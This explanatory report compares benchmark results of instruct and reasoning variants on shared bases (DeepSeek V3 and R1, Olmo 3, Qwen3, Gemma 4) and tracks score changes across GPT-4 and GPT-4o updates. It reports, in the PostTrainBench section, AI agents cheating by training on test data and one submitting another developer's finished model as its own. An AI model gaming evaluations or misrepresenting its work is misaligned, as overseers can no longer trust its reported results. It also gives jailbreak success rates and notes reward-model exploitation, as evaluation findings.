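| Test | R1-Zero | After cold-start fine-tuning | After first reinforcement learning | After second fine-tuning | R1 |
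|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

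The cold-start model scored 59.0 on AIME, well below R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the cold-start set. Still, it beat V3's 39.2 by about 20 points, though it was only V3-Base fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, with no reinforcement learning of its own. The second fine-tuning stage also started from V3-Base and produced a model that scored 78.1, level with R1-Zero after 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Once one model had found good solutions, supervised fine-tuning could transfer most of the AIME gain to a fresh copy of the base.

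R1-Zero remained the best of the five on GPQA and CNMO. Fine-tuning on the cold-start data lowered the GPQA score by almost ten points, and the later stages recovered only about half of that, so R1 finished at 71.5 against R1-Zero's 75.8. DeepSeek marks R1-Zero's GPQA result as statistically significant but doesn't explain the loss. Teaching the model a more human style of reasoning may have made it worse at some problems, a possibility that fits DeepSeek's reason for training R1-Zero without examples. DeepSeek also trained the two models on different mixtures of data and did not test which change was responsible.

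Two models built on V3-Base can be further apart than V3 and R1, which differ by 12 points on GPQA. V3 and R1-Zero differ by 17. R1 is a better product than R1-Zero, but its developer accepted lower scores on some tests to make it so.

The last stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points and the AIME score by less than two, or about half a problem. DeepSeek calls the gains in code and mathematics at this stage marginal. That is fair for AIME but not for Codeforces, where the rating rose by 283 points, its largest increase at any stage.

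### V3 against R1

The scores below come from DeepSeek, which reports V3-Base results for only some tests. LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming contest problems, and Chinese SimpleQA consists of short questions in Chinese about obscure facts.

| Test | V3-Base | V3 | R1 | R1 minus V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | not given | 39.2 | 79.8 | +40.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | not given | 36.2 | 65.9 | +29.7 |
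| AlpacaEval 2.0 | not given | 70.0 | 87.6 | +17.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | not given | 59.1 | 71.5 | +12.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4 | 75.9 | 84.0 | +8.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | not given | 42.0 | 49.2 | +7.2 |
| MATH-500 | not given | 90.2 | 97.3 | +7.1 |
| SimpleQA | 20.1 | 24.9 | 30.1 | +5.2 |
| MMLU | 87.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | +2.3 |
| IFEval | 58.6 | 86.1 | 83.3 | −2.8 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | not given | 68.0 | 63.7 | −4.3 |
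| Codeforces rating | not given | 1134 | 2029 | +895 |

On AIME, V3 solves about 12 of the 30 problems in an average attempt and R1 solves about 24. V3's Codeforces rating places it above 59 per cent of human competitors, and R1's places it above 96 per cent. On MATH-500, V3 already scores about 90 per cent, so R1's seven-point lead means it makes fewer than a third as many mistakes.

On some benchmarks where DeepSeek also tested the base model, V3's post-training raised scores more than the step from V3 to R1 did. V3 scored 27 points above the base on IFEval, where R1 did not improve on V3, and 11 points above it on MMLU-Pro, where R1 scored another 8 points higher. Ordinary instruction tuning accounts for much of the difference between the base and either V3 or R1, and R1's lead over V3 is concentrated in mathematics and programming contests.

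The two also differ in how easily users can get them to give harmful answers. DeepSeek combined unsafe questions with 2,232 jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get round a model's safety training. Without a filter, V3 gave unsafe answers 36 per cent of the time and R1 86 per cent. With the filter that DeepSeek uses to screen conversations in its own service, both rates fell below 5 per cent.

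DeepSeek ran nearly all of these tests itself. The main exceptions in *DeepSeek-R1* are four safety tests, with results taken from HELM, an independent evaluation platform. V3 and R1 are at most 2.2 points apart on each of them. These tests don't measure mathematics or coding, and they don't involve jailbreaks of the kind that separated the models in DeepSeek's own experiment. A week after its release, R1 also shared first place in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. This is independent evidence that R1 was a strong model, but these votes can't confirm the size of the AIME gap. Other evaluators can measure the gap themselves because DeepSeek published the weights.

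### Why checkable tasks moved most

Reinforcement learning can only improve a skill if something scores the attempts. DeepSeek used 26,000 reasoning questions in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, all with answers that a program could check. It left out mathematical proofs because it could not reliably tell whether a proof was correct. Reliable checking let DeepSeek train for thousands of steps without the model learning to exploit flaws in the scoring, as it did with the helpfulness reward model.

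Many of the training questions also resembled the test questions. The science questions were multiple-choice, like GPQA's, and mostly in its three subjects, chemistry, biology and physics. The mathematics questions included competition problems with a number or expression as the answer, as in AIME, and the coding questions were much like the contest problems in LiveCodeBench and on Codeforces. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, R1 did better than V3 in every field, but its gains were largest in areas such as mathematics and physics. R1 also did better than V3 in the humanities and social sciences on MMLU. This surprised DeepSeek, which suggested that a longer chain of thought might help the model understand the question.

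Software engineering is an exception. A program can check a software repair by running tests, but R1 is only seven points ahead of V3 on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on such problems because the checks take so long. For reinforcement learning to produce a large gain on a task, then, the task has to be quick to check and the developer has to choose to train on it.

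AlpacaEval is the opposite kind of exception, because R1 beat V3 by 18 points even though no program can check whether one piece of writing is better than another. The whole lead came from the last stage of training, when DeepSeek began to use its reward models. Before that stage the model scored 62.1, behind V3's 70.0. Another language model judges the test, and DeepSeek's reward model learned from V3's judgements of which answer was better, so the training target and the test were similar. In general, scores rose where DeepSeek had a reward for them, and rewards from a program stayed reliable for longer than rewards from a model.

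Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems probably adds little knowledge of obscure facts, since the problems give the model few new facts. The small gain on SimpleQA and the small loss on Chinese SimpleQA fit this explanation.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found a similar pattern across other pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on most benchmarks, with essentially no gain on about a tenth of them. Epoch AI thinks mathematics improved so much more than creative writing probably partly because it is easier to check, but points out that developers have also put a great deal of effort into mathematics. It adds that benchmarks mostly consist of closed questions that are easy to mark, the tasks where reasoning models do best. If so, benchmark scores like those in the table above probably exaggerate how far apart V3 and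 R1 would be on ordinary work.

### V3 and R1 helped to train each other

DeepSeek used an earlier, internal version of R1 in post-training V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this model generated solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. DeepSeek trained specialist models on these and ordinary solutions, and the specialists then produced the reasoning examples for V3's fine-tuning. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek built the internal R1 on V2.5, an earlier, smaller model. V3 had therefore already learned something from a reasoning model before it was compared with R1.

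To measure the effect of the R1 data, DeepSeek fine-tuned V2.5 with and without it. The data raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 74.6 to 83.2 and on LiveCodeBench from 31.1 to 37.4. It also nearly doubled the length of the average MATH-500 answer, from 769 to 1,510 tokens. DeepSeek didn't publish the same experiment for V3, but V3 was unusually good at mathematics for an instruct model of its time, and DeepSeek credits the R1 data. V3 scored 39.2 on AIME, while the next best model in DeepSeek's comparison scored 23.3.

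The comparison between V3 and R1 probably understates how far two models on one base can diverge, because V3 had help from R1. Without that help, an instruct model on V3-Base would very likely have scored lower than V3 in mathematics, which would have widened the gap to R1. Epoch AI considers the pair hard to interpret for this reason, and also because R1's recipe included ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so its lead over V3 does not measure the effect of reasoning training alone.

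DeepSeek also used V3 to help train R1. V3 rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning for the cold-start data, and R1's fine-tuning set included part of V3's. V3 also judged 66,000 pairs of answers to train R1's helpfulness reward model. Some of R1's ability to follow instructions and write well therefore comes from V3, and without that help R1 would probably be further behind V3 on tests like IFEval.

### What the base had already seen

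Both models are built on V3-Base, whose pretraining text included answers written by OpenAI models. Because both share that text, those answers can't explain the gap between V3 and R1 on their own, but they could explain why reinforcement learning worked so well on this base. DeepSeek says the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning, which allowed the base to produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. A base trained on different text might have gained less from reinforcement learning.

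DeepSeek tested reinforcement learning on a model whose training data could not have included outputs from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model was Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and 18.1 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 per cent for the instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning therefore raised scores without any text from o1, though the experiment doesn't rule out help from answers by earlier OpenAI models. V3-Base's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, so if that date is accurate, the OpenAI text in its pretraining data also came from earlier models.

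Leaked test questions are a more direct threat to the scores, because DeepSeek's filter could miss paraphrases. For post-training, DeepSeek used only mathematics problems from competitions held before 2023 and applied the same filter. But AIME 2024 took place several months before the base's cutoff, so the pretraining text could include web pages that discuss its problems in paraphrase. R1's extra training might then have made it better than V3 at using those discussions.

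DeepSeek checked this with newer problems. On the 15 problems of an AIME 2025 paper, V3 averaged 3.3 correct answers (22 per cent) and R1 averaged 11.3 (75 per cent). The gap is 53 percentage points on this paper and 41 on AIME 2024, so leaked questions are unlikely to be the main source of R1's lead. R1's score fell by only about five points between the two years, while V3's fell by 17. V3 may have benefited from leaked questions in 2024, or the 2025 paper may have been harder for it, but 15 problems are too few to tell which.

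### Different test conditions

In V3's report, DeepSeek limited every model to 8,192 tokens per answer, but it let R1 write up to 32,768. Most of V3's scores are identical in both papers, so DeepSeek probably reused the old results when it compared V3 with R1. The lower limit may have made V3 get a few more answers wrong. The effect is likely to be small, because even the version of V2.5 trained on R1's solutions averaged only about 1,500 tokens on MATH-500, though AIME problems are harder and may need more. The larger difference is that R1 uses far more tokens even when neither model's answers are cut short, which is part of how it works.

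A few of V3's scores changed between the two papers, which shows roughly how much retesting can move a result. On Chinese SimpleQA, V3 scored 64.8 in its own report and 68.0 in R1's. On Codeforces, it went from beating 52 per cent of competitors to 59 per cent, and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 40.5 to 36.2 when DeepSeek added newer problems. Using V3's earlier score, R1 trails it by one point on Chinese SimpleQA instead of four, so that gap is too uncertain to interpret, and R1's three-point deficit on IFEval is not much more reliable. R1's leads on AIME, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces are several times larger than any of these changes.

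## Do other open model families show the same gap?

Other open families show the same kind of gap, but its size varies widely. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same tests with the same settings on several families. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning version beat the instruct version on AIME 2024 by 11 to 55 points. The reasoning models scored 70 to 86 per cent and the instruct models 16 to 75 per cent. Most of the variation comes from the instruct models, because some developers now also train them with a good deal of reinforcement learning.

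### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 gives the cleanest comparison because the developers published scores after every stage of post-training. The table shows the two 32B branches in their final versions, which the team calls 3.1.

| Test | Think: fine-tuning | Think: preference training | Think: reinforcement learning | Instruct: fine-tuning | Instruct: preference training | Instruct: reinforcement learning |
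|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| GPQA | 55.7 | 57.6 | 56.7 | 41.3 | 47.9 | 48.6 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
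| Safety tests | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The base model scored 43.8 on MATH and 76.2 on MMLU. The team tested it with a different set of prompts, so the comparison is only rough, but post-training clearly added about 50 points on MATH and only 5 to 10 on MMLU. The instruct model already had nearly all of the MATH gain.

The two fine-tuning columns are the most surprising part of the table. The team started Instruct from the fine-tuned Think model, which solved 66 per cent of the AIME 2025 problems. Fine-tuning that model on short, direct answers took only a tiny fraction of the total GPU-hours, and the score fell to 8 per cent. The model had probably not lost its mathematical ability, but it no longer wrote the long working it needed to get the answers right. The earlier training on reasoning still helped. In an experiment with a 7B version, starting from the reasoning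 model raised the average of ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8, with the largest gain on MATH.

Reinforcement learning then raised Instruct's score on AIME 2025 from 23.3 to 57.9, with answers of up to about 16,000 tokens. By Morrison and colleagues' figures, this stage used about half a per cent of the model's total GPU-hours. Think's final score on the test was 20 points higher than Instruct's, less than half the gap between R1 and V3. V3 had only light reinforcement learning.

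Think also improved on some tests with more of the same training. The team first released it after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the run to 2,300 steps, which took another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and its score on IFBench, a harder test of following instructions about form, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Its AlpacaEval score fell by five points. Its GPQA score fell by 1.4 points, about the normal variation between repeated runs. The developers stopped because they ran out of compute, while scores were still rising.

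Small amounts of compute also produced large changes before post-training. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the total, and raised the average on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8 for the 7B base and from 48.4 to 69.7 for the 32B base. The last stage, on long documents, then reversed some of the gain at both sizes. These stages would barely change a compute total, even one that counted only pretraining.

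### Qwen3, with thinking on and off

Alibaba's Qwen3 models of April 2025 can answer in a thinking or a non-thinking mode. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of post-training for the largest models. Alibaba fine-tuned them briefly on long reasoning and ran reinforcement learning on only 3,995 problems with checkable answers, then used two more stages to add the non-thinking mode. The smaller models learned from the large ones by distillation, which took a tenth of the GPU-hours. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that only the 32B and 235B models learned both modes directly.

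In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, turning on thinking raised Qwen3 32B's score on AIME 2024 from 27.9 to 80.8. Its GPQA score rose by 13 points and its MMLU score by 3, while its IFEval score fell by 1. The biggest gain was on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles about matching people to attributes, where the score rose from 28.4 to 88.3. The pattern is similar to the one between V3 and R1, although here the same weights produce both sets of scores.

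The non-thinking mode still produces some reasoning, however, so it isn't a pure instruct model. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used another language model to check the non-thinking answers of three smaller Qwen3 models, and found some reasoning in 92 to 100 per cent of them, even though the passage reserved for thinking was empty. Qwen3 8B wrote about 4,100 tokens per AIME problem with thinking off and 11,400 with it on. The gap between the two modes therefore probably understates the gap between the thinking model and one with no reasoning training.

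Scores also depend on who runs the test. The same study measured 63.3 per cent on AIME 2024 for Qwen3 8B with thinking on, while Ettinger and colleagues measured 74.0. With thinking off, the two results were two points apart. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports a similar gap between thinking off and on for Qwen3 4B, from 20.7 to 61.7. The gap between modes is far larger than the difference between testers' results, but a gap of five or ten points between families may come only from how the tests were run.

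Thinking can add little when the non-thinking mode already does well. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a structured reasoning test in which Qwen3 32B got 96.1 per cent of the answers exactly right without thinking and 97.6 per cent with it. The researchers kept thinking off for their main experiments because the gain was too small to justify the extra compute.

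In July 2025 Alibaba replaced the combined models with separate Instruct and Thinking versions. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) found that the change mattered a lot for business tasks in which a model works as an agent. The original 235B model, with thinking off, barely beat a 14B model from the previous generation, while the July Instruct version of the same size ranked first overall. The shared name and size suggest, but do not confirm, that Alibaba kept the same base. Even with thinking on, none of the original models from 4B to 32B beat the older Qwen2.5 72B Instruct on these tasks.

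### Reasoning learned from another model

DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller Qwen and Llama models on answers written by R1. Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32B distilled model alongside Alibaba's ordinary instruct model, Qwen2.5 32B. The distilled model scored 70.3 on AIME 2024 and 61.8 on GPQA, while Alibaba's model scored 15.7 and 44.6.

The distilled model did worse than the instruct model on other tests, scoring 26.2 against 81.9 on AlpacaEval and 63.6 against 82.2 on the safety tests. The testers removed the thinking passage before scoring, so its length can't explain the AlpacaEval result. R1 itself did very well on AlpacaEval in DeepSeek's tests. The distillation passed on R1's skill in mathematics much better than its skill with open-ended requests.

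Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled version of this comparison. They fine-tuned three copies of one 7B Qwen2.5 model, each on 80,000 mathematics examples. One copy learned from R1's long reasoning, another from direct answers, and the last from a mixture. (They give the starting point as the base model in the text and the instruct model in a caption, but the copies share their starting weights either way.) The copy trained on reasoning scored 86.7 on MATH-500 and 33.3 on AIME 2024. The one trained on direct answers scored 53.1 and 2.3, and wrote about 430 tokens per MATH-500 answer, a tenth as many as the reasoning copy.

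The s1 project used even less data, about a thousand examples, and Ettinger and colleagues note that it used only supervised fine-tuning. All these models took little compute to train because another model had already done the compute-intensive work of finding good solutions.

### Which tasks and which bases

The table below gives the reasoning version's lead, in points, over the instruct version. The DeepSeek row comes from DeepSeek's own tests, and the other rows come from Ettinger and colleagues. Qwen3-VL is a later family that also accepts images, and Alibaba publishes separate Instruct and Thinking versions of it.

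| Base | Variants compared | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | V3, R1 | +40.6 | +29.7 | +12.4 | +2.3 | −2.8 | +17.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Instruct, Think | +27.3 | +45.7 | +5.8 | +8.7 | +2.6 | +11.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Instruct, Think | +12.8 | +28.6 | +8.1 | +5.5 | +5.0 | +9.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | thinking off, on | +47.8 | +33.0 | +13.1 | +5.0 | +1.1 | +10.7 |
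| Qwen3 32B | thinking off, on | +52.9 | +32.7 | +12.9 | +3.0 | −1.0 | +7.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Instruct, Thinking | +15.8 | +29.6 | +10.4 | +2.9 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | Instruct, Thinking | +10.9 | +14.6 | +6.0 | +1.4 | −2.6 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Instruct, R1 distillation | +54.6 | +29.6 | +17.2 | +3.4 | −3.2 | −55.7 |

The pattern by task is the same in every row. Scores rise most on competition mathematics and programming, by 6 to 17 points on GPQA, and by less than 10 points on MMLU. IFEval scores change by at most five points in either direction. AlpacaEval scores depend almost entirely on the recipe.

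People who vote on answers also see little difference between modes, at least in one strong recent family. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reproduces June 2026 ratings from Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 1,458 points with thinking and 1,456 without, each with a margin of error of five points.

Reasoning models can also do worse than instruct models. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared the two types at 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to mark reasoning errors in each answer, then counted how often a model that had made an error still reached the right result. On MATH-500, reasoning models did so 41 per cent of the time and instruct models 18 per cent. On LogiQA2, a logical reasoning test where spotting the form of an argument is often enough, reasoning models did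 so 11 per cent of the time and instruct models 25 per cent. The reversal is large, although the labels come from a language model and are only moderately reliable for some behaviours.

Base size has no consistent effect on the gap. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3-VL, the AIME and LiveCodeBench gaps are smaller at 32B than at 7B or 8B, but in the original Qwen3, the AIME gap is slightly larger at 32B. The Olmo comparison is uneven because the team capped answers at 8,000 tokens when it trained the 7B Instruct model with reinforcement learning and at 16,000 for the 32B. The larger models also have less room to improve.

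Gemma 4 gives some indication of the gap's size but is less useful for measuring it, because Google changed both the base and the post-training. The Gemma 4 report compares the new models, using the thinking mode added in post-training, with Gemma 3 27B, which does not think before answering. The 31B model scores 89.2 on the 2026 AIME and Gemma 3 scores 20.8. Because the 31B model also has a new base, post-training can't account for all of that difference.

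The smallest Gemma 4 has about 2.3 billion effective parameters, less than a tenth of Gemma 3 27B's, yet it scores 37.5 on the same AIME. It beats the larger model on LiveCodeBench, 44 to 29, but trails it on MMLU-Pro, 60.0 to 67.6. Reasoning training and better data can apparently make up for much of the missing size in mathematics and programming, but less of it in knowledge. Size still matters even in mathematics, since Gemma 4 12B scores 77.5 on that AIME, about twice the smallest model's score.

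### What an AI agent can do with one GPU in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much cheap post-training can improve small base models. AI agents, which are language models that can run code and search the web, each had ten hours on one H100 GPU to improve a base model's score on one test. The GPU time for each attempt costs at most about $30. Full post-training pipelines take thousands of GPU-hours, a figure for which the paper cites the work on VibeThinker, a reasoning model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

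The study used four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven tests. The average score gives more weight to tests on which the official instruct models improve least over their bases. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2 per cent, while the official instruct models averaged 51.1 per cent and the bases without post-training averaged 7.5 per cent.

The score of 7.5 is misleadingly low because base models have not learned the benchmark's chat format and often fail by laying out the answer wrongly. With a few solved examples and no chat format, the same bases averaged 18.1. Rank and colleagues report that no agent consistently beat 18.1.

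*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports more recent results for one of the bases, Qwen3-4B. The table shows them beside Rank and colleagues' scores for the same base with solved examples. BFCL tests whether a model can write correct calls to software tools, and HumanEval tests whether it can write short Python functions. ArenaHard tests creative writing, and HealthBench tests health advice. Another language model grades both.

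| Test | Base, chat format | Base, solved examples | Agent using GPT-5.6 Sol | Official instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | not given | 9.0 | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| ArenaHard writing | 0.4 | 19.2 | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| BFCL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| GPQA | 4.9 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| GSM8K | 21.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| HealthBench | 0.0 | 21.8 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 67.7 | 56.1 | 70.1 |
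| Weighted average | 4.5 | 31.7 | 36.5 | 44.8 |

Alibaba's post-training appears to add 64 points on HumanEval when the base model has to use the chat format, but only 2 when it sees solved examples. The gain on GPQA shrinks in the same way, from 28 points to 3. The gains that remain when the base is prompted fairly are in function calling, writing and competition mathematics. Agents that automate post-training have caught up somewhat since the first results. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that raised scores by giving the agent a more structured way of working, such as a separate search for training data.

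Agents do best on narrow tasks with an exact format. In the original study, an agent trained Gemma 3 4B to 89 per cent on BFCL, where Google's instruct model scored 67, and an agent-trained SmolLM3 3B scored 91 against the official model's 84. An agent also got Gemma to 33 per cent on GPQA against the official 31, but that is a lead of only about nine of the 448 questions. The official models have to handle every kind of request, while each agent needed to improve on only one test.

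The agents did worst on AIME and creative writing. Opus 4.6 averaged 5.0 on AIME 2025, no better than the base models given solved examples, and 7.8 on creative writing, compared with 70.2 for the official models. The choice of method is probably part of the reason. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always after fine-tuning and usually on a small share of tasks. Rank and colleagues expect that matching the official models will require reinforcement learning, distillation from stronger models or new methods.

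Some agents also cheated. A judge model checked each run's code for training on test questions or swapping in another model, and any run it caught received the base model's score. It flagged Opus 4.6, the best performer, in 12 of 84 runs. Kimi K2.5 once handed in Alibaba's finished instruct model as its own work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent behind the 89 per cent on BFCL, repeatedly trained on BFCL's test data with three of the four bases. The hosting site had labelled that data as training data. The 89 per cent presumably comes from a run that the judge cleared, but the judge can miss cases. The score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that ten hours of post-training can beat Google's.

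## How much does a deployed model change between post-training updates?

Developers also keep post-training models after release. They often release the new version under the old name, sometimes with a date attached, and don't always say whether it has the same base. These updates can substantially raise or lower benchmark scores. DeepSeek's first update of V3 raised its AIME 2024 score by 20 points within three months. OpenAI's November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored seven points lower on GPQA than the August version.

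### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same prompts. OpenAI offered both versions to developers as dated snapshots. The table shows the results in per cent. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

| Task | What counts as success | March | June |
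|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | correct answer | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Count the happy numbers in a range | correct answer | 83.6 | 35.2 |
| Easy programming problems | code runs exactly as written | 52.0 | 10.0 |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | exact match | 1.2 | 37.8 |
| US medical licensing questions | correct answer | 86.6 | 82.1 |
| Abstract visual puzzles | exact match | 24.6 | 27.2 |
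| Sensitive questions | model answers directly | 21.0 | 5.0 |
| Opinion survey | model gives an opinion | 97.6 | 22.1 |

GPT-3.5, which the team tested alongside it, often moved the other way. Its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

The study became famous for the more extreme figures in its first version, from July 2023. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6 per cent of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4 per cent in June. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made its best model worse.

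### Why a test made only of primes misleads

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed that reading in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They say a model's capability comes from pretraining, while fine-tuning regularly and cheaply changes its behaviour. After an update, a model can therefore stop showing an ability in response to a particular prompt but still have it.

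The prime-number test could not separate the ability to identify primes from a habit of answering "prime", because every number in it was prime. A program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent, and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On a test made only of primes, this change in GPT-4's usual guess looked like a collapse in ability.

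In October 2023 Chen and colleagues published a revised version of their paper that added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes. Their breakdown of right and wrong answers gives the accuracy on primes and on composites.

| GPT-4's accuracy, per cent | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6 | 2.4 |
| 500 composites | 70.4 | 99.8 |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0 | 51.1 |

The fall is now 33 points instead of 95, and June's score is no better than chance. The March version still looks better than Narayanan and Kapoor said, probably because the two teams tested different composites. Chen's team drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about four in five composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. The March version apparently recognized composites with small divisors and called most other numbers prime.

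The teams also interpret the same transcript differently. When asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March version listed every prime it would need to try, then declared the number prime without doing any of the divisions. Chen and colleagues present this as correct reasoning, while AI as Normal Technology calls it a pretence of reasoning. The critics' reading is more convincing, since the answer would have looked the same for a composite number with no small factors.

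The model's behaviour did change, though. When asked to think step by step, the March version wrote about 640 characters per question and the June version about four, just enough for the answer. The instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 per cent and left the June version's at 51. Without the instruction the two versions were less than nine points apart, so most of the loss came from an update that stopped the model writing out its working. Answers also shrank on the happy-number test, from about 2,160 characters to 10. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the change in behaviour on the prime-number questions.

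### Formatting that counted as failure

GPT-4's headline programming score fell by 42 points because the June version put its code between the marks that make a chat window display it as code. Those marks aren't valid Python, so the automatic judge rejected the submission. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the study had never checked whether the code itself was correct. The revised version does check this. With the extra text removed, the June model solved 70 per cent of the 50 problems and the March model 52 per cent, so the update had improved GPT-4's programming on this small test.

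Formatting also exaggerated an improvement. The March version scored 1.2 per cent on the Wikipedia questions because the software around it expected replies in a fixed layout, which the model often didn't use. The software then returned an error message, even when the answer was right. The June version scored 37.8 per cent, partly because the software could read more of its replies.

In a separate test of simple instructions, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets. Its success rate fell from 99.5 to 0.5 per cent because the June version consistently capitalised "Yes". This could break software that looks for the lower-case word, but it is almost no evidence about what the model can do.

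The changes in refusals look more substantial. GPT-4 became less willing to answer sensitive questions, and a well-known jailbreak drew direct answers from the March version 78 per cent of the time but from the June version only 31 per cent of the time. OpenAI may well have intended this. GPT-4 scored about four points lower after the update on the medical questions, the test in the table least affected by format or refusal.

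### From GPT-4's base to its June version

OpenAI let a few outside researchers use GPT-4's base model, so these changes can be compared with the total effect of post-training. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, gave a simple agent program 195 tasks, such as repairing a misconfigured server, making rough numerical estimates and answering GPQA questions with web access. The program let the model run commands on a computer and read the results.

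The agent completed 5 per cent of the tasks (±2 points) when it ran on the base model and 30 per cent (±6 points) when it ran on the June 2023 version. METR found this gain about as large as the difference between its best GPT-3.5 Turbo agent and its best GPT-4 agent, so on these tasks post-training improved performance about as much as a new generation of models did. METR left GPT-4 Turbo out of the comparison because it probably had a different base.

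METR then tried to improve the June version's results by adding tools, writing better prompts, and training a second model to choose among eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38 per cent, a gain too small to be statistically significant. With the same model, two popular open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simple one.

The 25-point gap is probably too large. METR's staff spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt. They also kept some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded at one or more of them, which favours tasks where models like GPT-4 can show a difference. METR's 8-point gain, on the other hand, may understate what further post-training could do, because OpenAI's service for outside developers allowed only supervised fine-tuning and METR couldn't apply reinforcement learning to GPT-4.

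### Three versions of GPT-4o

OpenAI sold three dated versions of GPT-4o in 2024. The scores below come from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, the company's public collection of tests.

| Test | May | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 49.9 | 53.1 | 46.0 |
| MATH | 76.6 | 75.9 | 68.5 |
| MMLU | 87.2 | 88.7 | 85.7 |
| HumanEval | 91.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA | 39.0 | 40.1 | 38.8 |

OpenAI had promoted the November version for more natural and engaging writing. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks commercial models, tested it within a day or so of release and found an even larger drop. Digital Trends reported that the GPQA Diamond score fell from 51 per cent for the August version to 39 per cent, and the MATH score fell from 78 to 69 per cent. On the company's overall quality index, the new version was level with GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's cheaper model.

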